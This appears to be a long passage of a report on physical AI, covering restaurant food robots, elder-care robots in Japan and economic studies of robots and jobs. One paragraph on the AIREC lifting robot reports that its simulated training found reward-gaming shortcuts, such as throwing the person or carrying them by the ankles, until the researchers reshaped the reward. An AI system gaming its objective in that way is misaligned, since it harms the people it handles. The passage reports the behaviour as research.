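| Sweetgreen's estimate: seven points of margin on $2.9 million of sales | $203,000 | 2.5 |

Four-hour shifts are more realistic than two-hour ones because hardly anyone will come in for two hours' pay, though staff may do useful preparation in the other two hours. The $30 row matters because New York has discussed a $30 minimum wage, as Restaurant Business noted in its report on the machine. The labour rows exclude servicing, which would increase the 5.5 years to 7.6 if it cost $25,000 a year.

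Sweetgreen's estimate is more than twice what the lunch shifts are worth, so most of the benefit must come from somewhere else. Its chief executive, Jonathan Neman, credited lower labour costs and ordering kiosks, which a restaurant can install without a robot. Average spending per order was 10% higher in the two automated pilot restaurants than in the surrounding markets. If food and packaging cost 28% of sales and nothing else rises, 10% more sales lifts a margin of 18% to almost 23%, which would account for most of the seven points. Restaurant Dive found it unclear whether the two restaurants had already outperformed their neighbours before the machines arrived.

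Sweetgreen's two pilot restaurants had a margin of 28% on average sales of $2.6 million, compared with 18.1% for the whole chain, according to MarketBeat's *Sweetgreen Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. But both were suburban restaurants where demand was far below 500 bowls an hour, so the result is weak evidence for the machine's speed.

Lower turnover adds only modestly to the savings from automation. Sweetgreen employs about 22 people per restaurant. If 70% leave each year and replacing each one costs $2,000, turnover costs about $31,000 per restaurant a year, and a machine that halved it would save about $15,000.

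### Hygiene and cleaning

Food machines must meet hygiene rules as well as robot safety rules. Most US states base their hygiene rules on the Food and Drug Administration's model Food Code, which requires kitchens to keep perishable food at or below 5°C if cold and at or above 57°C if hot. Staff must clean surfaces that touch perishable food at least every four hours, but surfaces in areas kept at 5°C or below can go 24 hours between cleanings, which is a good reason to refrigerate the whole dispensing line. EU law requires food businesses to identify where contamination could occur and monitor those points.

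These rules require surfaces that are smooth, free of cracks and within reach of staff, which excludes many of the joints, cables and exposed screws of an ordinary robot arm. Each dispenser also adds to the cleaning. If removing, washing and refitting one container takes a minute, 68 containers take more than an hour. Leipzig's kitchen needs about an hour of manual cleaning a day, to do work that would take it less than two hours at full speed.

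Allergens need a separate check because dispensers share a path. A few sesame seeds stuck to the turntable can end up in the next bowl unnoticed. Automation also doesn't prevent contamination that arrives with the ingredients. An outbreak of cyclosporiasis, an illness caused by a parasite that can contaminate fresh produce, reduced Sweetgreen's traffic in the third quarter of 2026.

### Breakdowns, menus and space

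A breakdown costs most when the machine is busiest. If the bowl machine stops for half an hour at lunch, customers want 75 bowls but the one remaining worker can make only 20. The restaurant loses 55 orders, or about $880. To guard against this, a restaurant needs a manual line and people who know how to use it, which reduces the saving from automation. Sweetgreen's *Form 10-K* (2026) warns investors that a lasting failure could force it to close the affected restaurants.

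Wonder planned to install its first machine in July and reported 99.99% uptime in mid-September. If the machine ran 16 hours a day for ten weeks, or 1,120 hours, that means less than seven minutes of downtime. This is an excellent start, but a single half-hour jam would have pushed uptime below 99.99%, so it is too early to treat the figure as a long-run rate.

Restaurant menus change faster than the machines that prepare the food. Sweetgreen's customers have been moving towards wraps, according to Fast Casual's *Sweetgreen sales slip again in Q3, October comps turn positive* (2026). A dispenser can portion the filling, but a person still has to roll the wrap. Each new ingredient also needs a container that releases it cleanly, which is difficult with sticky or leafy foods. Wonder uses the same type of dispenser for many ingredients, which should make menu changes easier.

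Space is a harder limit in older buildings. Converting an existing restaurant costs more than fitting the machine into a new one, and the restaurant has to close during the work. A restaurant with annual sales of $2.9 million loses about $56,000 in sales for each week it is closed. GoodBytz has shrunk its latest kitchen by 40% and put everything staff need to reach on one side, so it can stand against a wall. Hyphen, an American start-up working with Chipotle, puts its bowl machine underneath the serving counter. The machine can fill bowls and salads, which make up about 65% of Chipotle's digital orders, while people roll burritos above it.

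### Who pays, and what customers think

Sweetgreen, Chipotle and White Castle own their restaurants in the United States, but at most big burger and pizza chains, franchisees own the restaurants and would have to buy the machines themselves. An owner who earns 10% on $1.5 million of sales makes $150,000 a year, so a $500,000 machine costs more than three years' profit. The chain usually collects a percentage of sales, so it gains from a machine that increases sales but has little reason to help pay for one that only cuts wages. Renting makes more sense for franchisees, as long as the rent is less than the value of the labor hours the machine actually saves.

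Customer resistance has not been the main obstacle so far. Sweetgreen lists a bad reaction to automation among its risks, but 66% of its revenue now comes through digital channels, and many of those customers never see their food being made. Average spending was also higher at the pilot sites, which doesn't suggest that customers disliked the automation. In Leipzig, the cooking happens behind glass as an attraction, though Jendrischik notes that the employee also helps guests who are wary of the machine. Automation is riskier for restaurants that charge for service and atmosphere.

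### What went wrong before

Zume, a Californian start-up, used robots to spread sauce and move pizzas, and planned to bake them in ovens on the delivery trucks. SoftBank invested $375 million in 2018. Baking on the road proved difficult, partly because melted cheese slid about as the trucks moved. Zume also had to build a pizza brand, a delivery service and new machinery all at once. It stopped making pizza in January 2020, cut about 360 jobs, turned to packaging and closed in 2023.

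In 2018, Creator began selling burgers for about $6 in San Francisco, using a machine that ground the beef and assembled each burger to order. The machine worked, and the burgers had good reviews. But one restaurant had to earn back the cost of years of engineering, and it relied on office workers, who stopped coming in 2020. Creator has since closed.

Sweetgreen's case is more instructive because its technology succeeded, but making bowls faster can't help much when fewer people want to buy them. The chain bought Spyce, the start-up behind the Infinite Kitchen, for about $70 million in 2021 and sold it to Wonder for $186.4 million, including $86.4 million in Wonder shares. It can still buy machines at cost plus about 5%, according to Restaurant Business' *Sweetgreen to sell Spyce technology company to Wonder for $186.4M*. Sweetgreen sold Spyce because its own losses were worsening, according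 to Restaurant Dive. It lost $134 million in 2025, and sales at existing restaurants fell a further 6.4% in the third quarter of 2026, although they grew in October. Restaurant margins are down to 10.4%. The chain expects to open about ten restaurants this year, roughly half with the machine, and about half as many in 2027.

Newer firms mostly avoid having to attract customers to a new restaurant. Chef Robotics rents arms to factories that already have orders. Appetronix builds automated kitchens for airports, hospitals and universities, where people need food at odd hours and have few alternatives. Wonder owns the delivery service Grubhub and will put some of its new funding into robotics, according to Fast Casual's *Wonder raises $650M in Series D funding at $9B valuation* (2026).

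The best evidence that food robots work comes from food plants, where companies using them have reported higher output. In restaurants, three years of service at Sweetgreen show that a bowl machine can withstand daily use, but Wonder's plan to make food for several brands in one machine is only a few months old. Wonder may also have scaled back its plans. Restaurant Business reported that it planned 50 to 100 installations in 2027, while Wonder's September announcement promised "tens of locations", which could mean 50 or more but could also mean 20.

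## What robots do today in elder care

Care homes want robots mainly because they can't find enough staff, whereas restaurants mainly want to cut their wage bills. But the most widely used machines in care homes don't touch residents. Japan is the clearest example. Its government has subsidised care robots for more than ten years and pays the largest subsidies for machines that lift and bathe people, yet two-thirds of the country's residential homes use bed sensors every day and fewer than one in ten use a lifting aid.

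### The shortage of care workers

OECD's *Long-term care workers* reports an average of 5 paid care workers for every 100 people aged 65 and over across 31 countries, from 0.2 in Greece to 13.0 in Norway. The average was the same in 2023 as in 2013, although ageing is increasing demand. Families provide most of the remaining care. About one in eight people aged 50 and over gives unpaid care, according to OECD's *Ageing and long-term care*, so a low figure like Greece's probably reflects reliance on families more than a low need for care.

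The Japanese health ministry's *第９期介護保険事業計画に基づく介護職員の必要数について* puts the number of care workers at 2.15 million in the 2022 fiscal year and projects that the country will need 2.72 million in 2040, or 570,000 more. The workforce fell to about 2.13 million in 2023 and grew by only 487 people in 2024, leaving it about 590,000 short of the 2040 requirement, according to 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅* (2026).

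If the workforce stays at that size, each worker will have to do 28% more work by 2040 (2.72 ÷ 2.13), or about 1.5% more a year. Factories have often raised output per worker that fast. In care, the gain would have to come from automating tasks that machines can barely do yet, or from giving each person less care.

Most of this work happens outside care homes. Of Japan's 4.59 million recipients of long-term care in March 2023, only 0.96 million lived in a facility, according to GOLTC, a research network on long-term care. The shortage of workers who visit people at home is particularly serious, according to Asia News Network's *Nursing care workers in Japan fall to 2.13 million*. But the evidence on robots comes almost entirely from care homes, which have wide corridors, adjustable beds and staff on hand when a machine gets stuck.

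### Physical care, company and watching over

Care workers wash, dress, feed and lift people, keep them company, and check that nobody has fallen or wandered off. Each kind of work has its own machines, and the table shows how many Japanese homes use them.

| Work | Machines | Homes that had them, 2017 | Homes that use them daily, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting and moving people | Powered lifts; frames that a carer wears to support the back | 7.7% | 9.1% |
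| Walking, toileting and bathing | Powered walkers, bathing and toileting aids | 5.3% | – |
| Company | Talking robots, robot animals | 2.8% | 1.0% (all care services) |
| Watching over | Sensors that report when someone leaves the bed or falls | 14.9% | 66.7% |

The 2025 figures come from the Care Work Foundation, a Japanese public body that surveyed 8,955 care providers, as reported in Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026). The 2017 figures come from the same annual survey, but they cover only nursing homes and count ownership instead of daily use. Small differences between the columns therefore mean little, but the rise in sensors is too large for differences in wording to explain.

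A sensor saves carers a walk down the corridor and needs no attention until it raises an alarm, but they have to fetch, fit and put away a lifting aid. Japanese carers lift people about 40 times a day on average, according to 凤凰网, so a machine that adds three minutes to each lift would take up about two hours of a shift.

Staff want help with lifting. In a Korean survey of 115 nursing-home workers, reported in The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026), moving residents scored highest for burden, at 72.3 out of 100, and was the task for which they most wanted physical AI. Low use of lifting aids in Japan is therefore more likely due to dissatisfaction with the machines on sale than to a lack of need.

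Care providers have barely started using humanoids. A wheeled humanoid carried dishes on a tray during a trial at a hospital in Nagoya (Udinmwen, *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040*, 2026). The care-home operator Charm Care is investing 300 million yen in the humanoid maker donut robotics and has run experiments with it since July, according to a press release from APOC Wire, *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026). In *How large is China's companion robot market?*, Li, Chen and Yu (2026) report seeing a wheeled humanoid deliver supplies, fold clothes and tidy tables at a nursing home in Shenzhen. The Chinese state owns their newspaper, and they give no figures for how much staff time the robot saves.

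### What robots did to staffing in Japanese nursing homes

Most of what economists know about care robots and jobs comes from one group of researchers studying Japan. Simply comparing care homes that have robots with those that don't is misleading. In 2017, homes with robots employed an average of 48 care workers, compared with 40 at homes without them, but larger homes are more likely to buy robots. Homes that struggle to hire may also buy robots for that reason, which would make robots appear to hurt staffing.

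Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (updated in May 2026 and published in a journal in August), got round this with a method called instrumental variables. It needs something that pushes some homes to buy robots but has no other effect on their staffing. They used subsidies. From 2015 Japan's prefectures could spend central government money on care robots, typically paying half the price up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot, and some planned for far more robots than others. The calculation has two stages:

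1. adoption = a + b × (subsidised robots planned per nursing home) + controls
2. log(staff) = c + d × (adoption predicted by stage 1) + controls

Stage 1 isolates the part of robot adoption that the subsidies explain, and stage 2 estimates how staffing changes with that part. Across 857 nursing homes, one more planned robot per home raised the chance that a home had a robot by 43 percentage points (b = 0.43). The stage 2 estimate for care workers, d, was 0.28. Multiplying the two implies that staffing was about 12% higher where a prefecture planned one more robot per home. The method attributes that whole difference to the 43 in every 100 homes there that got a robot because of the subsidy, which gives 28% more care workers at each of those homes.

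| Outcome | Estimated effect of having a robot |
|---|---|
| Care workers | +28% |
| Nurses | +39% |
| All staff | +26% |
| Care workers on regular contracts | −8%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Managers who call staff retention a problem | −26 percentage points |

The whole increase was in non-regular staff, who have part-time or temporary contracts and fewer benefits. Because the sector is short of workers, keeping staff more easily may be the more valuable result.

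It is believable that robots increased staffing, but not by as much as 28%. The average home had 42 care workers, so it would have added about 12 after buying what was usually a set of bed sensors. The paper also treats changes in logarithms as percentage changes, which understates large increases. Converted exactly, the 28% increase becomes 32%, and the reported doubling of non-regular care workers becomes almost a tripling. Effects this large suggest that the estimates also reflect something else about the prefectures that offered subsidies, such as other government help for care homes. Prefectures with and without subsidies looked alike beforehand, and the researchers controlled for other support to care homes, but with only 47 prefectures these checks can miss a lot.

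The survey also counted workers, not hours worked. Japan's 2.15 million care workers in 2022 were equivalent to only 1.63 million full-time workers, according to MHLW's *第９期介護保険事業計画に基づく介護職員の必要数*. A home that replaces one full-time carer with two half-time ones reports more staff but provides the same hours of care. Eggleston and her co-authors say their data can't settle whether residents got more hours. The university's own account, Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, states the findings more strongly than the paper does.

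Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, three of the same economists, ran their own surveys of nursing homes in early 2020 and in 2022. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), they again found that homes with more robots had more staff and better retention, with the strongest link for monitoring robots. The effects were far smaller and much easier to believe. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they report that doubling a home's monitoring robots, from an average of 7.7, was associated with 3% more caregivers, or about 1.2 people.

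This study also found less use of restraints and fewer pressure ulcers, the sores that people get from lying too long in one position. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024) reports 26% fewer pressure ulcers and 7% fewer night-time falls. But homes with more mobility robots, which help residents move about, had more falls. Both can be true because a sensor alerts someone before a resident falls, while a walking aid gets people onto their feet who would otherwise have stayed in a chair. A family might accept that risk for the freedom to move, but the home should discuss it with them first.

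The results for residents are correlations. A well-run home may both buy sensors and turn its residents on time, and the pandemic disrupted every home between the two surveys. The staffing gains were uneven. Lee said in Engineers Ireland's *Study using robots in nursing homes brings about higher staff retention* that robots were associated with more demand for part-time, less experienced staff and less demand for experienced staff. An earlier version of the subsidy study, by Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, also found lower monthly wages for regular nurses.

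Neither study is a guide to the effects of physical AI, because the machines of 2017 each supported a single task that a carer was still doing and so could replace little of the carer's work. A robot that could put someone to bed alone would free substantial staff time, and a home might then hire fewer people. The homes in the subsidy study were also non-profits with fixed prices and a legal minimum of one carer or nurse for every three residents. A for-profit home under looser rules might make different staffing choices.

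### Lifting a person

Lifting people drives some workers out of elder care. In a Japanese government survey, 14.3% of former care workers gave back pain as a reason for leaving. Lifting is also the task on which care-robot research has made the most progress this year.

AIREC is a humanoid on wheels with 35 joints, developed at Waseda University in Tokyo. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) had it pick up a medical mannequin from a hospital bed, turn, and set the mannequin down in a wheelchair, with nobody helping during the lift. They believe no humanoid had done this before. The mannequin was 155 cm tall and weighed 15 kg.

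The robot learned the movement by reinforcement learning in simulation, in 2,048 virtual bedrooms at once, and reached good results in about an hour on one graphics card. Left to find its own way, the simulated robot did find ways of getting a person into a wheelchair. It threw them, or carried them upside down by the ankles. The researchers therefore added three things to the reward:

- The robot scored for bringing its hands and arms close to chosen points on the body, such as the left shoulder and thigh.
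- It scored for moving the person towards the wheelchair only while its hands and forearms stayed within about 30 cm of those points, which made throwing worthless.
- It scored for following a rough path that the researchers had drawn for the body, so that it didn't try to push the person straight through an obstacle.

In simulation, the method worked for bodies weighing 11 to 33 kg and 115 to 180 cm tall. Training with random shoves of 300 to 500 newtons taught the robot to hold the person closer to its chest.

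The real robot only replayed a movement recorded in simulation and did not react to the mannequin, so it worked more like the car plant's welding arm than like a robot with a learned policy. The mannequin's wrists and knees were loosely tied to make it easier to handle, according to 凤凰网. The same replay sometimes worked and sometimes failed. The paper gives no success rate, but it does show that a robot of this shape can make the movement.

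Robots lifted real people long ago. The Japanese robot RIBA could move a patient of up to 61 kg from a bed to a wheelchair and back, according to Asia Research News. But it followed a set path, and a caregiver did parts of the job, such as lifting the legs. AIREC's advance is that it works without a caregiver, who would otherwise handle most of what makes a real person harder to move than a mannequin.

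AIREC can carry about 35 kg, less than almost any adult weighs. To hold a 50 kg person half a metre from its body, each shoulder motor would need about 375 newton-metres of torque, but AIREC's are rated for only 220. Miller and colleagues note that stronger motors exist, so engineers can solve this, but stronger arms also do more damage when something goes wrong.

Holding up a 50 kg person takes about 490 newtons, more than three times the limit for a collaborative robot pressing on a trapped chest. To avoid causing pain, the robot has to spread that force over a wide area and detect immediately if it concentrates on a hip or a patch of thin skin. Tests on a mannequin can't show whether a lift hurts. Miller and colleagues consider whole-body touch sensing essential for future versions.

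People stiffen, slide, have spasms and grab the bed rail. In simulation, the policy could adjust to a shove, but a replayed recording can't. Using a policy that reacts would bring back the difficulty of guaranteeing that a neural network moves safely.

A carer says what is about to happen, waits for consent and stops if the person resists. Someone with dementia may agree to get up and change their mind halfway to the wheelchair. A robot would have to recognise the refusal, which may be only a clenched hand, and be able to put the person down safely from any point in the lift. AIREC's training did not cover this.

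A lifting robot would also have to meet ISO 13482 and probably medical-device law, and be more reliable than any single home could test.

A hoist with a sling already lifts people safely, so robots that lift people have to compete with it. The hoist's drawback is the time staff spend fitting the sling. *CART-MPC* (2025) describes robots that work with the equipment caregivers use and do the awkward job of tying the straps. This approach looks likely to reach care homes sooner, because the hoist still does the lifting, where a failure could kill someone. Miller and colleagues argue that one humanoid could use the same abilities for many care tasks and go where no hoist can. They may be right in the long run. The Japanese programme behind AIREC aims to have a robot change a nappy by 2030, though the programme's recent history suggests it may take longer.

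### When robots add work

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home, first watching how staff worked without robots and then what happened when three arrived: Hug, a lifting machine; Paro, a furry robot seal; and Pepper, a small humanoid. He describes the attempt to use them as a failure in AAGE's *Relatives and Robots*, and also wrote a book about it, *Robots Won't Save Japan*.

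Staff stopped using the lifting robot Hug within days, because wheeling it from room to room took longer than lifting residents by hand and only a few residents found it comfortable. The robotic seal Paro was more popular, but staff had to watch over it as well as the residents, because one resident kept trying to pull off its fur and another would not eat or go to bed without it. The robot Pepper led exercise classes, but residents joined in only if a carer stood beside it, copied its movements and repeated what it said.

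"The care robots themselves required care", Wright wrote, in a passage that Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes. Staff had to move, clean, start up, explain, supervise and store them. The sum is easy to do before buying:

minutes saved per day = uses × (minutes by hand − minutes with the robot) − daily upkeep

If a lifting machine saves two minutes on each of ten daily lifts but takes half an hour a day to fetch, charge and clean, it adds ten minutes to the home's daily work.

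Wright studied one home, and the robots there were old designs that couldn't adapt to anyone. Eggleston and colleagues cite reviews that support much of his account. The reviews found technical problems, maintenance and the job of mediating between robots and residents, but also relief from some physical strain. Wright's account doesn't contradict the economists' results, because they found the strongest gains with monitoring robots, while he followed a lifting machine, a robotic seal and a humanoid, which are kinds of robot that Japanese homes still rarely use. A robot that moved itself into place, cleaned itself and needed no explaining would remove most of the upkeep in the formula, but nobody has yet measured one over months in a care home.

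### Company, deception and surveillance

Companion robots raise different objections, because they may work as intended and still be the wrong thing to give someone.

The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow objected in 2006 that a robot can't care about anyone, so a person who feels cared for by it is deceived, and those who supply it profit from the deception. The usual reply is that people enjoy dolls, films and soap operas without being fooled. That works for a resident who knows Paro is a robot, but it is weaker for someone with advanced dementia who thinks the seal is alive. In that case, the best defence is that Paro comforts them and that staff don't lie if they ask about it.

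The evidence that Paro, the robotic seal, comforts residents is mixed. In a New Zealand trial with 40 residents, published in 2013, those who had sessions with Paro for 12 weeks became less lonely than those who didn't. A larger Australian trial by Wendy Moyle and colleagues, published in 2017, assigned 28 care homes, with 415 residents who had dementia, to Paro, to the same seal with its robotics switched off, or to usual care. Residents given Paro showed more pleasure and less agitation in video recordings than those given usual care, but did no better on a standard agitation questionnaire. Compared with the switched-off seal, Paro was better only at holding people's attention. Much of the benefit therefore came from having something soft to hold and someone to bring it, so a home with a small budget could reasonably try a stuffed animal first.

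Newer companions can hold a conversation, unlike plush toys, so these trials may understate both their benefits and their risks. At the Shenzhen nursing home, one robot listens to residents' stories and sums up their feelings. The home's vice president told Li and colleagues that this eases loneliness, but she offered no measurements. Industry insiders in the same article worried about privacy and addiction.

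One objection to care robots is that they could make older people lonelier by replacing human contact. In a survey of 104 older Koreans, 29.8% worried that fewer people would come to see them if they had a robot, and 31.7% disliked the idea of a robot touching them, according to The Korea Daily. The most common worry, at 41.3%, was that the robot would be hard to use. Robot makers reply that machines will do the lifting and laundry and leave staff free to talk, and Lee and colleagues did find staff effort moving towards "human touch" tasks. But homes don't have to use the saved time that way, and a manager under pressure may find it easier to defend a machine that does 40 lifts than a carer who sat with someone for an hour. Homes that promise more conversation should be willing to measure how much residents get.

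Robot care can harm or protect a person's dignity. Being washed by a machine can feel like being handled as a thing, and nursing staff most oppose using robots for bathing, feeding and emotional support. But some people would rather have help from a machine than a stranger when they need the toilet, because a machine doesn't see them the way a person does. The only way to know what someone prefers is to ask them, and to ask again later in case their preference changes.

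Surveillance is the objection that applies to the most people, since bed sensors are the only technology that most Japanese care homes use. A sensor alerts staff when a resident gets up and shows how often and at what hour it happens, and a camera shows much more. In return, the resident may sleep without a carer opening the door every two hours, and the home has less reason to use restraints. That seems a good exchange if the device collects only what the alarm needs, if residents or their families can refuse it, and if the home doesn't use it to justify having too few staff at night to handle an emergency.

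### Who pays

Japan's care insurance sets prices nationally, so a nursing home can't charge more because it has robots. It usually can't take in more residents either, because long-stay homes are about 97% full. In the subsidy study, revenue grew no faster in homes with robots than in homes without them. A robot therefore has to pay for itself by lowering costs. The main cost is staff, but the law sets a minimum number, and homes already can't find enough.

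The government fills part of the gap. A regional fund now pays up to 300,000 yen per device, and up to 1 million yen for lifting and bathing robots, according to Actu Alt Plus. Care insurance also pays a bonus to homes that keep using robots and software after buying them, according to Digital Agency's *Field Productivity Dashboard*. The higher of its two rates is worth roughly 1,000 yen per resident a month, or about 740,000 yen a year for a home with 62 residents. Paying for continued use is better than paying for purchase alone, because many homes have bought robots and then stopped using them.

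An alternative to subsidising robots is to pay carers more. Care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, barely above the minimum wage of 902 yen. At that rate, the 1 million yen subsidy for one lifting robot would buy about 1,040 hours of care, or half a year of a full-time worker. It would buy fewer hours now because wages have risen, and hiring an extra carer at one home may leave a vacancy at another. Still, to be the better use of public money, a lifting robot should free at least as many hours over its life as the subsidy would buy.

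The same problem is worse for general-purpose robots, because Digit costs $44 an hour if it works five hours a day, far more than a Japanese carer's wage. For now, the case for humanoids in care rests on jobs that nobody will take at the wage offered, and that wage depends on what the insurer will pay.

The savings also often go to someone other than the care home that buys the equipment. If bed sensors prevent a pressure ulcer or a broken hip, the health insurer saves the cost of treatment, while the home saves some nursing time at most. If a robot helps someone live at home for another year, the gain goes to the family and to whoever would have paid for the nursing home. American homes have the same difficulty, because public programmes set the price for about three-quarters of their residents. South Korea's health ministry plans to support care robots through vouchers and its public supply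 of welfare equipment, which puts more of the cost on the body that stands to save. Where no such scheme exists, a home that wants a robot should ask its insurer or local authority to share the cost before it signs a contract, and support the request with figures on falls and ulcers.

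## What robots have done to jobs and wages

Economists have studied robots and jobs mostly in factories, which have used industrial arms for decades. Those arms repeat programmed movements, so the results don't transfer directly to physical AI, but the factory studies are still the largest body of evidence on what happens to workers when machines take over manual tasks. The Japanese nursing-home studies found more staff in homes with robots. The factory studies disagree about whether robots add or remove jobs, largely because some count jobs only at the firms that buy robots and others count all jobs in the surrounding area.

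### How a robot can remove jobs and add them

The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, treat production as a list of tasks, some of which robots can do. When robots learn another task, they displace the people who did it. But production also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more, and firms need more people for the tasks that robots can't do. For one industry, the change in employment L is

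d ln L = −dθ ÷ (1 − θ) + (1/α) d ln Y − (σ + 1/α − 1) d ln P

Here θ is the share of tasks that robots do, Y is total output in the local economy, P is the price of the industry's product, and α is the share of the industry's costs that goes to workers and robots. The symbol σ measures how strongly customers respond to price; at σ = 1, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 1%.

Suppose robots take over a tenth of an industry's tasks and do them for 30% less than people cost, the saving Acemoglu and Restrepo assume. With their α of 0.67, the price falls by 2%. If σ is 1, as they assume for whole industries, cheaper goods raise employment by 3% and displacement cuts it by 10%, a net loss of 7%. This leaves out any growth in the wider economy.

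A single firm's customers respond much more strongly to lower prices, because they can switch to it from a rival. If σ is 5, the value Acemoglu and Restrepo use for goods traded between areas, cheaper goods raise the firm's employment by 11%, more than offsetting the displacement. The same robot can therefore add jobs at the firm that buys it and reduce them in the industry as a whole.

New tasks, such as maintaining the robots, can also create work. Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* reports on later work by Acemoglu and Restrepo, which found that since the 1980s new tasks have appeared more slowly and have mostly benefited highly skilled workers. Economists have to measure the size of all these effects because theory alone can't determine it.

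### The American estimate

Nobody counts robots town by town, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how many each area probably had:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per worker in that industry)

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used the same approach for Germany, where carmakers added more than 100 robots per thousand workers between 1994 and 2014. A district with a tenth of its jobs in car making would therefore count as gaining more than ten robots per thousand workers from that industry alone.

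Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 American commuting zones, areas where most residents also work. To separate advances in robotics from problems specific to American companies, they predicted robot use in American industries from its growth in European countries that were further ahead in adopting robots.

Between 1993 and 2007 the United States added about one robot per thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that an increase of that size lowered an area's share of people with a job by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77%, compared with an area that gained no robots. That is about six jobs lost per robot. About a third of the lost jobs were in factories. The rest were in construction, retail and personal services, whose customers had less to spend.

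The national loss is smaller than the local one because people across the country buy the cheaper goods and share in the profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model to estimate it at 0.2 percentage points of employment, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and 0.42% of wages, or $168 a year for someone earning $40,000. The national figure is less certain than the local one because it depends on the model's assumptions, including that a robot does the work of three people, though reasonable changes to them made little difference.

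### Jobs lost per year

The extra 120,000 robots eliminated about 400,000 jobs by the national estimate and 756,000 by the local one. Over 14 years, that is 29,000 or 54,000 jobs a year.

The United States added about two million jobs a year between 1993 and 2007, and without robots it would have added perhaps 1.5% to 3% more. The estimated job losses from robots in a year also equal less than a day of ordinary layoffs, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 1.8 million layoffs and discharges in a typical month of the mid-2000s. That comparison is less fair, because most people who are laid off find other work, while the robot estimate is a lasting fall in the number of jobs.

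Robots also explain little of the decline in factory work. American factories lost nearly three million jobs in those years. Even if the local estimate held nationally, robots would account for about 270,000 of them. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that Chinese imports reduced employment about two and a half times as much as robots did.

Yearly job losses may be higher now. American factories installed almost 38,500 robots in 2025, which would eliminate about 127,000 jobs at 3.3 jobs per robot. That is an upper limit on this estimate, because many new robots replace old ones.

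### Does the method isolate the effect of robots?

The American estimate is right only if areas with many robots had no other reason to lose jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread, employment and wages in the areas that later had the most robots followed the same trends as elsewhere. Their results barely changed when they accounted for imports from China and the decline of routine jobs. Areas more exposed to other kinds of machinery or to computers did no worse than others, which suggests that the estimate doesn't just reflect the effects of investment in general.

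The main weakness of these estimates is their reliance on the car industry. The industry's share of local jobs explains 67% of the variation in robot exposure between areas, and it carries between 50% and 90% of the weight in the main estimates. Anything else that hurt areas with many car jobs could look like an effect of robots, and American carmakers were losing customers to foreign rivals in the same years. Predicting robot use from European data doesn't solve this, because it identifies the same areas as the most exposed.

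Robots had similar effects on employment in car plants and in other industries, and the results held without Detroit, the most exposed area. So robots probably did reduce employment in the areas that adopted the most, but the size of the effect is less certain. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the effect on employment was about 40% smaller and the effect on wages 40% larger.

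Regions with similar industries tend to have similar economic ups and downs, so the 402 German regions that Dauth and colleagues studied provide less independent evidence than they seem to. When the researchers corrected for this, neither the loss of factory jobs nor the gain in service jobs was statistically significant at the 5% level, though both had been before.

### Results from other countries

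In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries. They estimated that robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth and reduced the share of work done by low-skilled people, without significantly reducing total employment. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, found that these effects collapsed when they left out industries that use hardly any robots. This is a serious objection, because those industries, such as education, differ from car making in many other ways.

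*Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) uses Japanese robot makers' records of what they charged for each type of robot to estimate how robot prices affected employment. Welding robots became much cheaper while assembly robots did not, so robot prices fell more for industries that weld a lot than for those that mostly assemble. A 1% fall in the price of an industry's robots led it to use 1.5% more of them and employ 0.44% more people.

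Three studies examined individual companies. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020), in *Robots and Firms*, followed about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers a year and compared firms that bought robots with similar firms that didn't. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, linked Dutch firms' robot imports to their employees' tax records. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had imported robots worth about €2,500. That is very little for an industrial arm, but other thresholds gave similar results. *Robots and Work* covers American factories from 2010 to 2022.

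*How do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2025) uses repeated surveys of the same households in China to measure the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure, roughly the gap between a typical place and a clearly more robotised one.

| Study | Country and period | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | United States, 1990–2007 | 3.3 fewer per robot nationally |
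| Dauth and colleagues | Germany, 1994–2014 | 1.7 fewer in factories and 2.0 more in services per robot |
| Adachi and colleagues | Japan, 1978–2017 | 2.2% more per extra robot per thousand workers |
| Giuntella and colleagues | China | 7% fewer per standard deviation of exposure |
| *Robots at Work* | 17 countries, 1993–2007 | No significant change in the total |
| Koch and colleagues | Spain, 1990–2016 | 10% more at firms with robots |
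| Acemoglu and colleagues | Netherlands, 2009–2020 | 4% more at firms with robots |
| *Robots and Work* | United States, 2010–2022 | 15% more at plants with robots, almost no change across the industry |

Adachi and colleagues put the comparable American figure at minus 1.6%, so the two countries differ by almost four percentage points for the same number of robots. The regional studies also count jobs in restaurants and warehouses, but nearly all the robots behind their estimates worked in factories, so the studies can't show what happens to staff when a restaurant or warehouse installs its own robots.

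### Why the results differ

Firms with robots grow partly by taking business from firms without them. In Spain, when robot users accounted for half of an industry's sales, the other firms had lost 10% of their jobs, and more of them closed. If the two groups started with equal numbers of workers, the 10% gain at firms with robots would offset the 10% loss at the others, and the closures would lead to a net loss of jobs. The American plants show much the same pattern. Studies of only the firms that adopt robots will therefore nearly always show better results for jobs than studies of a whole region.

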